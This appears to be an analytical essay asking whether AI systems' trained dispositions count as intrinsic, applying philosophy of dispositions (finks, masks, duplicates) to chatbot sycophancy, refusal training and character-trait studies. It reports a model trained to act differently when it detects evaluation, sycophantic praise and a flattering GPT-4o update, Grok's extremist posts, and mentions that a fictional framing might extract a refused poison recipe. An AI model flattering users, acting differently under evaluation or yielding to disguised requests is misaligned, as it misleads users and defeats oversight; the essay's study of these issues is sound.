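# Whether trained behavioural dispositions in AI systems can count as intrinsic to their design

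## What it means to call an AI system's behaviour built in

A behavioural disposition of an AI system is what the system would do, or would probably do, under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. People often describe such dispositions as built in, saying that a chatbot is built to flatter, refuse or deceive. Others reply that the chatbot behaved that way only because of the situation someone had put it in, which may mean its instructions, the person it was talking to, or an artificial test. This disagreement reflects an older philosophical distinction between intrinsic properties, which a thing has independently of its surroundings, and extrinsic properties, which depend on them. Mass is the usual example of an intrinsic property, while weight is extrinsic because it changes with the strength of gravity. Whether a trained disposition can be intrinsic in anything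 like this sense depends on what kind of thing an AI system is, and on what people mean by "built to".

### From base model to product

The core of a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model, a network of simple processing units in many layers. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and these numbers, set by training, determine how the model responds to any input. Nobody writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and the network comes to rely on patterns that this process found in the data. A critic therefore cannot find a line in the weights that instructs the chatbot to flatter, so "built to" cannot mean quite the same thing for a chatbot as for a clock.

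Developers first pre-train the network, running it through an immense body of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which predicts text but is not yet an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the base model to an author. They give the example of a short story about two former colleagues after the same job, which a model can continue sensibly only if it keeps track of what each of them wants. To make such a model act as an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's next turn. On this account, the helpful figure the user seems to be talking to is a character in a text.

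Post-training then makes that figure more helpful and more reliable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. Staff first train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, while others measure whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the developer's intentions therefore affect the weights only through the scores, which can favour behaviour that nobody intended.

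The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a trained model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. The deployer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages, and may add tools that let the model search, run code or make purchases. Another company can use the same model to build a customer service bot. The task, instructions, tools and audience together form the deployment context, and one set of weights can serve many contexts at the same time.

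### Dispositions and their conditions

The standard example of a disposition is fragility. A glass has the disposition to shatter when struck, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that the glass need not actually behave in any particular way to have it. A glass that never leaves the cupboard is as fragile as one that broke this morning. Something about the glass itself makes it fragile, and an earlier version of the entry gives the irregular atomic structure of a glass vase as the ground of its fragility. For AI systems, the corresponding term is "internal basis", which means the properties inside the system that, together with the triggering conditions, cause the behaviour. Philosophers disagree about how to analyse dispositions, but the plain notion is enough to begin with.

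A 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, described by Marks and colleagues, gives an example of a disposition in a language model. The experimenters trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it puts type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) into its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then did insert type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was under evaluation. Its disposition is to write type hints when it sees signs of an evaluation. A copy of the model that never sees such signs still has this disposition, just as a glass that never leaves the cupboard is still fragile. A description of the disposition has to include the condition, because the plain statement that the model "writes type hints" is true only some of the time.

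Suppose an assistant runs in two products with the same weights but different system prompts. In a general chat product, users paste in drafts of essays and stories, and it praises the weak ones nearly as warmly as the good ones. In a code review tool, it simply tells engineers when a function is broken. The chat behaviour is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Is the assistant built to flatter if it does so in only one of the two products?

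Real assistants show the same kind of unevenness as the invented one. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) compared the amount of praise in a model's reply with an estimate of how much the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's likely ability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. Its overall rate was 12.0%, which is far from its rate on either moral reasoning or chemistry. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. How much praise is warranted is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies independently agreed only moderately with the researchers (an average kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Still, the gap between 42%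 and less than 1% seems too wide for taste to explain. The comparison varies the subject matter but not the product, and a different product, with its own instructions and audience, could affect the rate more or less than a different subject does.

### Location, stability and origin

Three people could agree on every fact about the flattering assistant and still disagree about whether it is built to flatter. The first cares about location, that is, whether the behaviour has its basis inside the system. This person notes that chat and code review run on the same weights, so unless the chat product's system prompt asks for encouragement, something in the weights must cause the assistant to praise hopeful writers. The second cares about stability, or whether the behaviour holds across contexts, and argues that a real flatterer would flatter the engineers too. The third cares about origin, or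 whether training or design produced the behaviour, and wants to check the training records to find out whether anybody rewarded praise.

In ordinary talk, and sometimes in technical writing, people do not distinguish between a trait's origin, its location and its stability. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, a teaching text on post-training, defines character training as work that crafts traits "into the weights, creating a stable base persona underneath every conversation", which covers all three. This may fairly describe what developers aim for, but the three properties do not reliably occur together.

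*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors more and more often. ChatGPT at the time offered a "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times the rate elsewhere. The prompt could explain that difference, but OpenAI's staff also found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the training datasets. As mentions rose in training under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by almost the same proportion in samples without it. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, used the words more than its predecessor had. OpenAI concluded that the habit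 had spread from the Nerdy condition to others. Its evidence was this parallel rise and the presence of creature words in GPT-5.5's own training examples, but it had no comparison run without the reward. If OpenAI is right, the habit had a basis in the weights and originated in training, although it varied greatly across contexts and nobody had intended it.

Two episodes involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, illustrate the difference between where a behaviour originates and how it appears to users. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt and said the underlying model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts around it. Engadget's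 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the Grok team traced the change to a code update on the night of July 7 and removed the code. That same month users noticed that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering on sensitive subjects. The Decoder (2025) reported that this was not in its official instructions. xAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap and promised to fix the model itself, which suggests that the company located the cause in the weights. Both diagnoses come from xAI, which had reasons to prefer blaming a stray instruction over blaming the model. An instruction to mirror extremist posts also produces extremism only if the model follows it.

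Whether something is inside an AI system depends on what counts as the system. *AI character is a big deal*, by the research organisation Forethought, counts the system prompt and any output filters as part of what carries an AI's stable dispositions. The July instruction was inside Grok by that definition, but outside it if only the weights count.

Not all behaviour that comes from training is designed. Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful content and joy when they finish a hard piece of debugging, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards this. They think it likely that the model draws on human characters in its pre-training data. If so, training produced the behaviour without anyone designing it. Training can also produce behaviour that goes against the design. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's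 main model, markedly more sycophantic, although OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI attributed the change to several adjustments, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### What hangs on the answers

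Suppose a school wants to use the flattering assistant as a writing tutor. The school knows how the assistant behaves in chat and in code review, and needs to predict which of them tutoring will resemble. Learning that training produced the flattery does not settle this. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained a model on documents that portray AI systems behaving badly, at a stage between pre-training and post-training. The model behaved worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to vanish after post-training for reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests in chat and agent tasks. These are early results on one model, but together with the goblins, which spread to settings where no one had rewarded them, they make it hard to defend a simple rule about how far trained tendencies spread.

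A developer who wants to remove the flattery can retrain the model or give it new instructions. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed both the instructions and the model within two days. It changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* sets out longer-term plans that also cover both training techniques and system prompts. The success of a new instruction is weak evidence that the old instructions were at fault. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so the company added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool, and later published a command that lets users remove it. The instruction did not change the weights, so deployments without it get no benefit, which is a practical reason to care where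 a behaviour has its basis.

Courts have begun to face the matter as one of responsibility. Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, alleges in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI and its chief executive designed ChatGPT "to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with the chatbot, call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in a suit reported by Fortune (2025). OpenAI blamed misuse, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company works to manipulate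 users and build dependency.

"Deliberate design choices" is a strong claim about a behaviour's origin because it includes intent, whereas "misuse" is a claim about the situation in which the behaviour appears. The two sides can end up arguing about different things, because a behaviour may come from training and still need a certain kind of conversation to bring it out. In its account of the April update, OpenAI concedes a good deal about origin and nothing about intent, although it admits launching the update after some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The account offers little direct evidence about the Raine case, because those conversations began in September 2024, months before the update.

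There are four competing views of what makes a disposition built in. On the internal-basis view, a disposition is intrinsic if the properties that produce the behaviour when triggered are inside the system, even if the trigger is rare. On the trait view, only tendencies that appear in much the same way across many contexts are intrinsic, so an assistant that flatters some users but is blunt with engineers does not have a built-in tendency to flatter. On the situationist view, most apparent traits are products of the prompt, the user or the method of measurement. On the conditional-profile view, the whole pattern is built in, such as praising essays and being blunt about code, and the system carries that pattern from one deployment to the next.

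## The view that a disposition is intrinsic when its basis lies inside the system

On the internal-basis view, an assistant that flatters hopeful writers but is blunt with engineers still has an intrinsic disposition to flatter, so long as something in its weights causes the praise. The view comes from a long debate among metaphysicians about the dispositions of objects such as glasses, wires and keys. Many of them assumed that a thing's dispositions belong to the thing itself, and Voudouris and colleagues assume much the same when they call AI propensities intrinsic features. Others reject the assumption, and what it implies depends heavily on how one defines a disposition.

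### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

On the simple conditional analysis, which is the obvious definition of a disposition, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus exactly when it would give that response if the stimulus occurred. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if somebody struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis. To apply it, one must first translate an everyday word into a stimulus and a response. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* describes a live wire as one disposed at noon to conduct current when a conductor touches it. "Sycophantic" might become "disposed to praise work beyond its merits when a user presents it", and much will depend on getting that translation right.

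In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin produced a counterexample, a device called an electro-fink. When attached to a dead wire, it senses that a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the conditional is true even though the wire is dead until then. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact, so that the live wire fails the conditional. Philosophers call a disposition finkish when the stimulus would remove it.

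Defenders of the simple analysis can object to the example's timing. If the wire stays live for even an instant after contact, they can argue, it should conduct for that instant, and if it goes dead at the very moment of contact, the example requires a kind of causation that does not exist. Lewis (1997) answers in *Finkish Dispositions* that many responses take time, and a disposition can disappear before the response is complete. If the response is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone, the reverse device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker.

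A mask leaves a disposition in place but blocks the process that normally leads from the stimulus to the response. Thick packing, for example, would let a fragile glass survive a blow without making the glass any tougher. Mimickers produce the response in something that lacks the disposition. In an example from Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, yet few people would call it fragile.

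In an AI product, an output filter that deletes insults acts like packing material. It stops insults from reaching anyone but doesn't change the model. A tester who sees only the filtered product learns that the product would not insult users, but cannot infer that the model has no tendency to do so. A product that added a stock compliment to every reply would mimic flattery, even if the underlying model were harsh.

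Chance is a further difficulty because, as Hájek points out, something can have a disposition even though it might not display it when the stimulus comes. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt on different runs, so saying that it "would flatter" is nearly always too strong. One definition of a causal basis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, allows for chance. When a disposition is probabilistic, the basis and the stimulus together only have to be enough to give the response the right chance of occurring.

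### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis keeps the conditional but adds a causal requirement. On his account, a thing is disposed to give response R to stimulus S exactly when it has some intrinsic property B such that S and its having B would together cause R if S occurred and the thing kept B for long enough. B must also be everything the thing itself would contribute to that cause.

Supposing that the thing keeps B deals with finks, because the live wire would conduct if it kept whatever makes it live. B must also be everything the thing itself contributes to causing the response. This requirement excludes a glass that has half of what it needs to break and would acquire the other half only on being struck. The half it already has would help cause the breakage, but the glass is not yet fragile.

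The basis B must also be intrinsic. Lewis illustrates this with Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist and will make anyone who bothers Willie regret it. If having such a brother could count as the basis, Willie himself would have the disposition that makes him dangerous to bother, but Lewis thinks it clearly belongs to the brother. His general principle is that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. It follows that if an electron's charge turned out to depend on the state of its surroundings, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another, which Lewis is willing to accept.

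The formula allows things with the same disposition to have different internal structures. Some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular, others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. Lewis leaves open whether fragility is the particular structure or the more general property of having some such structure. This flexibility is useful for AI, because models from different companies can share a tendency to overpraise despite having quite different weights. Researchers can call them all sycophantic without finding the same mechanism in each.

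Masks are harder for the formula to handle. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck, yet it does not break. Lewis recommends describing the stimulus more exactly. A poison is then a substance disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote, and whether one also says that the antidote masks a simpler disposition may be only a matter of terminology. For the styrofoam dish, the response needs a more exact description. Fragility seems to require breaking by a direct and standard process, so being broken by a man with a grudge does not count. Other concepts do not have this requirement. HIV, for example, is a lethal virus even though it mostly kills by weakening the defences against other infections.

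The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension in saying that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, and not disposed to break when struck. An identical unpacked glass surely is disposed to break when struck. The two glasses would then be duplicates with different dispositions, which contradicts the principle Lewis used to deal with finks.

### Whether every disposition is intrinsic

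Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. According to *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park, 2017), she first checks whether a property has enough of four marks of a disposition: a characteristic response, circumstances that typically bring it about, a conditional linking the two, and an openly dispositional phrase for the property in the language. If it does, she asks whether one of two perfect duplicates in different surroundings could have the disposition while the other lacks it. If so, the disposition is extrinsic.

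A city that bombers could destroy is vulnerable. If a defence system outside the city starts shooting down every hostile aircraft, the city is no longer vulnerable, although nothing inside it has changed. An object weighs less when it is carried to the Moon, although the object itself stays the same. Saturn stops being visible when clouds cover the sky. McKitrick also borrows a case from Sydney Shoemaker, in which a key loses its disposition to open a certain front door when somebody changes the lock.

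Park replies that the city was vulnerable all along. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so a city can be vulnerable without ever suffering harm, and the bombs would harm it if someone destroyed the defences. The key would also open the door if someone put the old lock back. Park defines a thing as having a disposition when, under some condition, it would interact with another object in a certain way. This definition rules out visibility as a disposition, since looking at Saturn makes no difference to Saturn. Park adds that a single glass in an otherwise empty universe would still be fragile, and that the key's shape and solidity already explain how it turns a lock, so extrinsic dispositions add nothing to the explanation.

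The reply about the city proves too much. Park's conditional removes the defences, and if we may change the surroundings that freely, almost anything has almost any disposition. A rubber ball would shatter if it were cold enough, but that hardly makes it fragile. It also seems wrong to say that the defences have left the city as vulnerable as before. The reply about the key is better because we can say exactly what stays the same, which is the key's disposition to open locks of a certain shape. Weight, which Park mentions only in passing, can be treated similarly. The object on the Moon keeps its disposition to press down with a given force in a gravitational field of a given strength.

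The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with McKitrick that not all dispositions are intrinsic. An advocate of the internal-basis view can accept this and keep most of the view. Vulnerability and the disposition to open the front door are extrinsic, but each depends on a narrower intrinsic disposition plus some facts about the surroundings. It is then useful to ask which of an AI system's dispositions are of the narrower, intrinsic kind.

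### Copying the weights into another deployment

Digital systems suit the duplicate test unusually well, because engineers can make the duplicate. Suppose a company copies the flattering assistant's weights, number for number, from the chat product into the school's tutoring product. Like the proviso about laws of nature, the test needs a proviso that the same program runs both sets of weights with the same settings, since weights do nothing until a program runs them, and the settings affect which of the likely words it picks. The test also assumes that the disposition belongs to the weights, which is open to dispute. Under these conditions, the copy would give the same replies as the original, with the same probabilities, if it received the same system prompt and conversation.

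A copy of the type-hint model would keep its habit, and a copy of the flattering assistant would overpraise essays if it received the chat product's prompt and a hopeful writer's draft. Other dispositions would not carry over to a copy. If the chat product has a purchasing tool, the original may be disposed to spend users' money without asking. A copy in a tutoring product with no such tool could not spend anything. It would keep only a disposition to issue a purchase command when a tool is available, much as the key keeps its fit to a certain shape of lock. The copy may also lose the original's safety from hostile users, if a filter in the chat product provided it.

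Context-sensitive behaviour passes this test as easily as uniform behaviour, because the test compares two copies under the same stimulus, not one copy under different stimuli. Both copies praise the essay and both fault the code. Many intrinsic properties in physics also have effects that vary with circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing dispositions with many stimuli, notes that the force on an electron varies with its distance from another charge. Nobody infers from this that the electron's charge comes from its surroundings.

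So a critic who says that the assistant "only flatters in chat" has not yet given a reason to deny that the flattery is intrinsic. The critic would have to show that the flattery comes from the chat product, for instance from a system prompt that asks for encouragement. But passing the duplicate test is little help to the school, which can infer only that two copies in identical tutoring products would treat the same pupil alike, not whether either would flatter.

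### Refusal training: removal or an internal mask

Refusal training is a harder case for the internal-basis view because, unlike copying, it changes the weights. If a base model learned the chemistry of some poison from its pre-training text, it would continue the opening lines of a laboratory manual on the subject with the method. Developers then post-train the model until it declines requests for the recipe. The training may have removed the old disposition, or the disposition may still be there, behind a mask that is now part of the model.

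A fink works by changing an object when the stimulus arrives. A request for a recipe changes none of the model's weights, so if the disposition belongs to the weights, a fink cannot be removing it. If the disposition survives, something inside the model must be masking it, and philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own dispositions.

Lauren Ashwell thinks an object can have a disposition even when something inside the object stops it from showing. A poisonous berry with an indigestible skin is safe to swallow while the skin is intact, but it would be odd to say that peeling the berry makes it poisonous. Ashwell also argues that the opposing view undermines the idea that ordinary dispositions are intrinsic. Suppose two identical glasses each have an inner safeguard that would stop them breaking, and a sorcerer stands ready to disable the safeguard in one of them if it is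 struck. If that glass is fragile because it would break, and the other is not fragile because its safeguard would protect it, then whether a glass is fragile depends on the sorcerer, who is outside it.

Sungho Choi takes the opposite view. He denies that a glass is fragile if it has the microstructure of a fragile glass but also has an intrinsic property that would destroy that microstructure as soon as anything struck it. On this view, dispositions differ from properties such as shape, since a triangle that would turn into a rectangle whenever someone began counting its corners is still a triangle until the counting begins. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* develops the same idea. Choi's everyday example is aluminium, which resembles metals that rust but immediately forms a protective oxide skin. Hardly anyone would call aluminium disposed to rust.

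The closest parallel to refusal training is an argument about people who make mistakes in arithmetic. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird consider the proposal that such a person is still disposed to follow the rule for addition, but has contrary dispositions that sometimes mask this one. They reject the proposal because at least some of those contrary dispositions are relatively permanent and belong to the person. The effects of refusal training are also meant to last, and they are stored in the model's weights. By Handfield and Bird's reasoning, the trained model has no disposition to hand over the recipe on request.

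Defenders of internal masks answer the aluminium case by asking whether one could remove the safeguard without adding anything. One can peel the berry, but aluminium stops forming its protective skin only if somebody turns it into a different material, such as an alloy, with new properties of its own. An experiment could apply this test to the refusing model. If a small change to the weights brought back an accurate recipe without teaching the model any chemistry, that would suggest the old disposition had only been masked. If the model had to learn the chemistry again, the old disposition was gone.

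Even the first result would need careful interpretation. Post-training adjusts the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, rather than adding a separate part that engineers could later remove, so it may be hard to tell whether a given edit only removed something. Knowing a recipe is also different from being disposed to give it on request. The base model was disposed to continue a laboratory manual, but it may never have been disposed to comply with a request, since it was not yet an assistant and could have followed a bare question with ten more questions. If an edited model now answers willingly, its knowledge of chemistry may come from pre-training, and its willingness from the same post-training that taught it to refuse.

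In OpenAI's experiment with documents about badly behaved AI systems, the bad tendency faded after post-training for reasoning. That training may have erased the tendency or only covered it up, and more behavioural tests of the same kind could not show which.

Lewis accepts internal finks, and says that one glass can be disposed both to break if struck and not to break if struck, provided that one of the two dispositions is finkish. But his formula accommodates internal masks less well. If the refusing model keeps all its knowledge of chemistry and still refuses a plain request, the knowledge and the request do not together produce the recipe. By the formula, the model is therefore not disposed to supply it.

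For most purposes, describing the stimulus exactly is more useful than calling a disposition "masked". If the model refuses a plain request but gives the recipe when the user disguises the request as fiction, it is disposed to give the recipe under that disguise. Ashwell and Choi could both agree to this, and every copy of the weights would share the disposition. The concept of masking becomes useful when someone plans to change the weights, because a developer who releases them wants to know how little work it would take to undo the refusals.

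### Whether everything a model does becomes intrinsic

The most serious objection to the internal-basis view is that it makes every behaviour a user can elicit from a model intrinsic. Once the input and settings are fixed, the weights determine the reply, or at least the probability of each possible reply. If the stimulus is described exactly, as everything the user typed, then any reply is caused by that stimulus together with an intrinsic property, the weights. The model would therefore be intrinsically disposed both to insult people and to console them, and calling a behaviour intrinsic would give no information about it.

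The best reply concerns how everyday words are translated into stimulus and response. A model that insults a user when told to shows a disposition to follow instructions. The same weights produce a compliment if told to compliment the user, so the prompt determines which of the two appears. Calling such a model insulting is a little like calling the styrofoam dish fragile, because the response occurs, but not in the way the word implies.

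This reply works well when the prompt already specifies the response, but it does not explain away behaviours the prompt leaves unspecified. One example is the excessive praise for users' moral reasoning in the sycophancy comparison. If nothing in a submission asks for flattery, obedience to the user does not account for the praise, so something in the model must contribute to it. Similarly, signs of an evaluation do not mention type hints, so the link between the two has to come from the weights. One can therefore ask how much of any behaviour the prompt specified. The answer will often be a matter of degree, as it was when Grok's instructions led it to mirror the posts around it.

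The reply is weaker where the everyday word refers to an outcome. "Insulting" probably implies that the insults come from the speaker, but something can be dangerous without doing the harm itself, just as a virus can be lethal without killing directly. A model that supplies a poison recipe because somebody told it to is dangerous, and its obedience explains the danger without reducing it.

"Follows instructions" is also too simple a description of most assistants. Suppose that one model insults anybody on request, while another will mock a politician but refuses to mock a child. Both follow instructions in general. Handfield and Bird would object to saying that the second model has the general disposition and its refusals mask it, because the refusals are lasting and internal. An accurate description has to list the kinds of instruction each model obeys. "Insults children when told to" is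 then once again a genuine difference between the models, with its basis in their weights.

Another way to limit the objection is to count cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way when it would do so in a suitable proportion of the situations where the stimulus occurs. Almost any model insults someone under some prompt, but an insulting model would do it in a good share of ordinary conversations. The proposal also allows one model to be more sycophantic than another. However, it is hard to decide which situations to count and how much weight to give each. A glass has a fairly familiar range of knocks and drops, whereas a model may serve schoolchildren in one product and programmers in another, and the proportion could differ greatly between them.

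The reply therefore corrects the label but does not reduce the number of intrinsic dispositions. Under Lewis's formula, the obedient model still has a disposition to insult when told to insult, and that disposition has an intrinsic basis. An advocate of the internal-basis view can accept this and say that most intrinsic dispositions are not worth mentioning, such as the glass's disposition to cast a faint shadow at noon. But flattery, unlike the teapot, is worth mentioning because of how much of the behaviour the model supplies and how widely it does so, and neither depends on where the basis lies.

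## The view that a built-in disposition must hold across situations

On the trait view, a disposition is built in if it holds across a wide range of situations, and a basis in the weights is not enough. Advocates expect a built-in tendency to recur across tasks, distinguish one model from another, and predict behaviour not yet observed.

One reason for these demands is practical. The school that wants a writing tutor needs a short description of the assistant that will still be true in a product the school has not tried. "This assistant flatters" is such a description only if the assistant flatters in most settings, and it helps the school choose a supplier only if other assistants flatter less.

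Consistency across situations is also evidence about what causes a habit. If a habit persists when the task, the instructions and the tools all change, no particular task, instruction or tool can be producing it, and the obvious remaining candidate is the model. Experimenters can make this argument without looking inside the weights, but it rules out only the factors they changed. For example, a habit that persists through twenty rewordings of a question may still disappear when the model is given a different task.

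### Traits as scores

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, an early attempt at precision, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) defined a trait purely by behaviour, without reference to the model's internals. They defined it as a score, obtained by drawing inputs from a stated distribution, collecting the model's replies, and applying a measure to all the inputs and replies together, such as the percentage of questions answered truthfully. A model exhibits the trait consistently to the extent that repeated samples give scores close to that one, as shown by a small mean squared deviation. In one experiment they drew 100 yes-or-no questions designed to reveal hostility to LGBTQ people, and repeated the draw 100 times. GPT-4's scores were less hostile and more tightly clustered than those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

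Consistency in this sense is a property of a model together with a distribution of inputs, and it can hide large differences in how the model responds to different kinds of input. Suppose a test set is half weak essays and half faulty code. The flattering assistant praises the essays and criticises the code, so it scores around 50% on every large sample. By the definition, it consistently exhibits moderate flattery, although none of its individual responses is moderately flattering.

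Ward and colleagues also tested whether traits stayed stable within a conversation. They began each conversation with ten answers of varying harmfulness or truthfulness and checked whether the model's later answers matched them. They called a trait stationary if it stayed the same regardless of the earlier answers, and reflective if it mirrored them. GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary, whereas that of davinci, an older OpenAI model, rose and fell with the examples. But GPT-4 became less truthful after longer runs of false answers. The results are mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the questions were multiple-choice, but they showed that a model could be stable on one trait and not on another.

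### Stability from one question to the next

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used much more data than earlier work. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and told them to answer only "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. Models can favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked about each sampled pair ten times in each order.

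They then tested whether the answers were consistent with one another. Their statistical model gives each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices are more reliable when the two means are further apart relative to the spread. If an AI model's preferences were inconsistent, utilities fitted to some pairs would be useless for predicting its choices on others. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the choices on pairs held back from the fitting, against 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

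Mazeika and colleagues also found that, in larger models, a simple linear readout of the internal activations predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This gives some support to the internal-basis view as well. The experiment is good evidence for traits in some respects, since it repeats questions, varies the order of the options, and predicts new answers. But every question in the main experiments has the same form, and each answer is a stated preference rather than an action. Coherent preferences also need not be distinctive, since two models could have identical, perfectly coherent preferences.

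*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) measured how distinctive individual models are. Ten models with publicly available weights rated over 100,000 words five times on 14 scales that psychologists use, including pleasantness, concreteness and morality, producing 74.9 million ratings. The analysis treated each rating as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the word shared across models, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, the model's distinctive response to that word, and noise. These distinctive responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word is associated with men or women. In data simulated without them, the share stayed below 0.033%.

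Kriegmair and Wulff also found that a model's deviations on 13 scales predicted its deviations on a held-back scale between 1.74 and 3.43 times as well as other models' deviations did. This is fairly strong evidence that models differ in ways that go beyond noise, but its bearing on traits is less clear. The models gave only numerical ratings of isolated words, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when words appear in context or predict anything else a model does. They also set aside each model's general tendency to rate high or low as response bias, although general leniency is close to what most people mean by a trait. Their 16.9% therefore measures only the more specific differences between models.

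### From ratings to advice

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used situations closer to assistants' everyday work. They turned statements from human personality questionnaires into about 2,500 situational judgement tests, of which 2,357 passed checking. Each test is a short everyday dilemma with two possible actions, only one of which expresses a trait. In one, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team is asks whether to admit it. Nine in ten human respondents advised hiding the fear, whereas Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet recommended admitting it.

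The tests covered empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Each of 25 models wrote 20 replies to every dilemma in its own words, and another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended. The dilemmas that divided the human respondents are the most useful for the trait view, because they have no accepted answer for a model to repeat. On these dilemmas, a model usually gave the same advice in more than 90% of its replies, but different models favoured different actions. Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that different training procedures produced these different dispositions, although they compared finished models and did not vary the training.

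The 90% figure describes repeated answers to one dilemma, so it shows consistency across repetitions, not across situations. The trait scores cover many situations, but only as averages. A model that recommends the impulsive action 60% of the time may be mildly impulsive about everything, or reckless about holidays and careful about money. The experimenters used only single messages and told the models to commit to one course of action, so the study cannot show whether the same leanings persist through a long conversation or appear when a model acts for itself rather than advising someone.

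All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This result does not apply directly to the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, who used forced choices rather than self-ratings. Still, a model's coherent answers about what it prefers may be a poor guide to what it does.

### Changing the persona

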